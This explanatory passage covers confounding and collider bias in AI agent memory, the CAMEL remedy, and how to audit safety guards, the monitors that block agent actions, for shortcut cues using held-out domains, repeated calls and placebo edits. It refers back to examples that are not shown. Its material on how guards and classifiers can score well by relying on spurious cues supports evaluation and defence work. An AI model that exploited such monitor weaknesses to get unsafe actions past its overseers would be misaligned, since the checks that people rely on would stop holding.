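The first check is to *condition* on the common cause, which means comparing only runs with the same type of task. When the researchers did this with the partial correlation that OSCAR applies to heatmaps, the correlation between the fridge visit and success fell from 0.62 to 0.03. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, conditioning on brand reduced the correlation between a high customer rating and a successful purchase from 0.51 to 0.09.

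A correlation can also vanish when the feature does cause success. Cooling the tomato leads to success by changing its temperature, so among runs where the tomato ended up equally cold, cooling would no longer predict success. The researchers therefore first built a causal graph from the order of events and the rules of each environment, and considered only pairs with no causal path between them. They also treated a correlation as gone if it no longer differed significantly from zero. With WebShop's 81 logged runs, that would include any correlation below about 0.22, so the check could miss a modest direct effect.

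The second check is an intervention in which the researchers edited the runs to make one set where the common cause stayed fixed and another where it varied. If the common cause explains the pattern, the correlation should disappear in the first set and remain in the second. In simulators such as ALFWorld, they could replay the runs with the variable fixed. For shopping runs and conversations, they used one language model to rewrite the relevant passage and another to look for contradictions, so some edits may have changed more than intended.

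Sometimes nobody has recorded the common cause. For example, well-tuned agents may both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, but the records don't show how well tuned an agent was. The researchers used a recorded stand-in for such causes and acknowledged the remaining uncertainty. Their spiral example is hard to interpret because they report that the exploration pattern still correlates with success when it is held fixed, and a feature that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything.

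Selecting which records an agent sees can also create a pattern that is absent from the full set, which is called *collider bias*. Suppose a shop's search page shows every product that is cheap or fits the request, and that price and fit are unrelated in the full catalogue, with each combination equally common. Half of the cheap products on the page fit, but all of the expensive ones do, because expensive products that don't fit are left out. The benchmark is based on the assumption that an agent misled by such a page will think a cheap product is more likely to fit. In this example cheap products on the page are less likely to fit, so some answers classed as collider bias in the benchmark may have another cause.

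### What memory did to performance

The researchers found 21,972 patterns in ALFWorld, WebShop, a set of simulated science experiments and a set of long conversations. They inserted records with these patterns into the agents' memory and asked questions such as whether a task would succeed, given that the agent had gone to the fridge first. The table shows results for the language model Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld with four memory systems. The last three columns give the share of cases in which the model followed the misleading pattern.

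| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved accuracy on the original tasks. AriGraph scored highest, so a developer who looked only at those results would choose it, but it also followed the misleading patterns most often. The model without memory never saw the inserted records, so it had little opportunity to follow their patterns. The comparison shows that agents follow misleading patterns that they retrieve, but it doesn't show how often such patterns arise in ordinary use.

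The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the agent stores and retrieves records. Memory systems often represent each record as a list of numbers and look for records with similar lists. CAMEL subtracts from a record's list the average for records already written in the same situation, which is meant to remove what they share because of that situation. It stores a record if it is new, whether or not the agent succeeded. At retrieval, it ranks records lower if their numbers depend heavily on features that vary mainly between situations.

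With Llama 4 and G-Memory, CAMEL raised accuracy on ALFWorld from 83.4% to 91.0%. It reduced the three rates of following misleading patterns from 41.9% to 22.9%, from 57.6% to 38.3%, and from 34.2% to 15.8%. The subtraction can't affect the first record in each situation, because there is no earlier record to average. Agents that write only one record before moving on would depend on CAMEL's other steps.

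#### Rules that come back after deletion

Some agents also store general rules that a language model has inferred from earlier runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule can return after it is deleted, because the program has saved a run in which the agent followed the rule and the language model infers it again from that run. Their remedy is to keep the runs, write new guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards.

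Agents using Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 41.6% of ALFWorld tasks when they stored only runs, 33.3% when they stored runs and rules, and 54.7% with the remedy. But with Gemma-4-31B, adding rules to the stored runs helped on two of the three benchmarks. The remedy also chooses a type of guidance for each task, so discarding the rules may not explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it.

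### Three levels of claim

The records that developers use to test agents can contain cues too. A *guard* is a model that checks an agent's next action and blocks it if it seems unsafe. Developers test guards on recorded steps labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) distinguishes three claims an auditor might make about a cue in such records.

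A record is x = (s, z), where z is the suspected cue and s is everything else needed to judge the action. The label is y, and the guard's decision g(x) is 1 if the guard blocks the action and 0 if it doesn't.

1. *The cue predicts the labels.* The auditor applies a simple rule r that sees only the cue and computes a score S = M({(r(zᵢ), yᵢ)}), where M is a measure such as F1. Like other partial-input tests, this doesn't prove that the cue is irrelevant to safety, or that any guard sees or uses it. In the AgentHarm-Traj dataset, the source file of a step determines all 731 labels, but a guard may never see the file's name.
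2. *The guard's decisions go with the cue.* Within a group C of comparable records, the auditor computes Δ = E[g(x) | cue present, C] − E[g(x) | cue absent, C], the difference in how often the guard blocks. This doesn't prove that the guard uses the cue, because records with the cue may differ in other ways. Seven guards all blocked safe steps more often when a certain marker was present, by 3.6 to 74.1 percentage points, but the marked steps also came with different requests and histories.
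3. *Changing only the cue changes the decision.* If T is the edit, the auditor computes p = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))], the share of records on which the decision changes. This is the violation rate of an invariance relation. It doesn't prove that the guard relies on a shortcut unless the edit preserves everything relevant to safety. An unchanged decision doesn't prove independence either, since the guard's risk score may have moved without crossing the threshold for blocking.

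An experiment on agents that use tools shows why the third kind of test is useful. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 mathematics problems and 500 factual questions that it could answer by searching the web. Every factual question began with a meaningless web-index label. When the researchers later put the label in front of school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would hardly have revealed the change.

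With another cue, the effect on harder mathematics problems was 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, and zero when 70% were. Yang and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain. They removed most of the effect by subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each tool call that a language model judged unnecessary.

### Holding out a whole domain

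Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a simple rule on AgentDojo-Traj, a dataset of 1,220 steps from four domains, including banking. For each tool name, the rule records whether most training steps with that tool were unsafe. For names not in the training data, it predicts the most common training label. The rule does not use the user's request or what the agent is about to do with the tool.

The rule had an F1 score of 0.901 when the training and test steps came from a mixture of all the domains. Its score fell to 0.495 when the researchers trained it on three domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each domain. Only 211 of the held-out steps (17.3%) used a tool name from the training data. The rule labelled all the others safe and so missed 209 unsafe steps. On the 211 steps, its F1 score was 0.797, lower than the 0.81 it would have had by labelling them all unsafe. The mixed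 test could not show that the learned names were of no use in a new domain.

A guard can also get a high F1 score for reasons unrelated to its judgement. In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so a guard that labels every step unsafe scores 0.836. Harmful interactions average 7.3 steps, compared with 1.7 for harmless ones. TS-Guard scored 0.902 when every step counted equally, but 0.719 when every interaction did.

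Fomin (2026) found a similar gap between the two kinds of test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a larger study of malicious-prompt classifiers using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.997 on ordinary held-out prompts and 0.912 when he left out one whole dataset at a time. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Since many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, recognising the source often revealed the label. But the gap also appeared in datasets that contained both kinds, so single-label datasets don't fully explain it. Some of the gap may arise because a new dataset contains attacks that are harder to recognise.

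Holding out a domain can't expose a cue that all domains share, a limit it has in common with external validation in hospitals. In AgentDojo-Traj, the marker from the screen of seven guards appears in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Using the marker isn't necessarily a shortcut, because it shows that a text came from an outside source, which is relevant to the risk.

### When the same input gives different answers

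Earlier relation audits mostly compared one answer to an original input with one answer to an edited input. This comparison can mislead when a model's answers to the same input vary between calls. Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to remove random choices, but answers can still vary. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents at this setting and found that 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail for one model and 12.7% for another.

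Suppose a guard blocks a certain step 90% of the time, whether or not the auditor has edited it. A single comparison would show a changed decision in 18% of cases, although the edit has no effect. For such guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead estimate the change in the probability of blocking:

Δ_T = (1/n) Σ {Pr[g(T(xᵢ)) = 1] − Pr[g(xᵢ) = 1]}.

In the example, Δ_T is zero. Estimating Δ_T precisely usually requires several calls for each version. The auditor should also interleave the versions. If all the original inputs ran on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, an update to the company's model or servers in between would look like an effect of the edit. Demirkiran and Ernstberger made three calls for each of five versions of 64 steps, 960 in total, in a mixed order. Δ_T is an average of signed changes, so opposite changes can cancel out, as in the pacemaker test. An auditor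 therefore also needs the results for individual steps.

#### A placebo edit

Repeating the calls doesn't show whether any change to the input would have had the same effect. A *placebo edit* tests this by changing only the formatting, such as the spaces and line breaks around the data. The auditor subtracts its effect from that of the real edit. The placebo serves the same purpose as replacing one meadow with another in the cow pictures, but it is only a partial control because replacing a word may change a model's output more than adding a space.

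In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much such harmless changes matter when models call tools. They gave three models 150 tasks and made small changes to the prompts, such as collapsing spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy hardly changed, but each model passed a somewhat different set of tasks when the prompts changed. The paper reports that these changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating the same prompt.

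That comparison mixes two scales, because the figure for changed prompts measures variation in individual tasks, while the figure for repeated prompts measures variation in the average over 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller. The paper's correlations between repeated runs make it possible to compare both at the level of individual tasks. There, changing the prompt caused about as much variation as repeating it for one model, nearly twice as much for another and about five times as much for the third. A placebo is still useful, but some models need one more than others.

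#### Checking that the label still applies

Neither control can show that the edit preserved the correct label, which was also a problem in the text audits. To check this, people should judge whether the action is safe without knowing which version they are reading or what the guard decided. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run this blinded check. In their experiment, rewording the records changed one model's decisions but barely affected another's. They conclude that the first model is sensitive to the exact changes they made, but not that it relies on a spurious cue.
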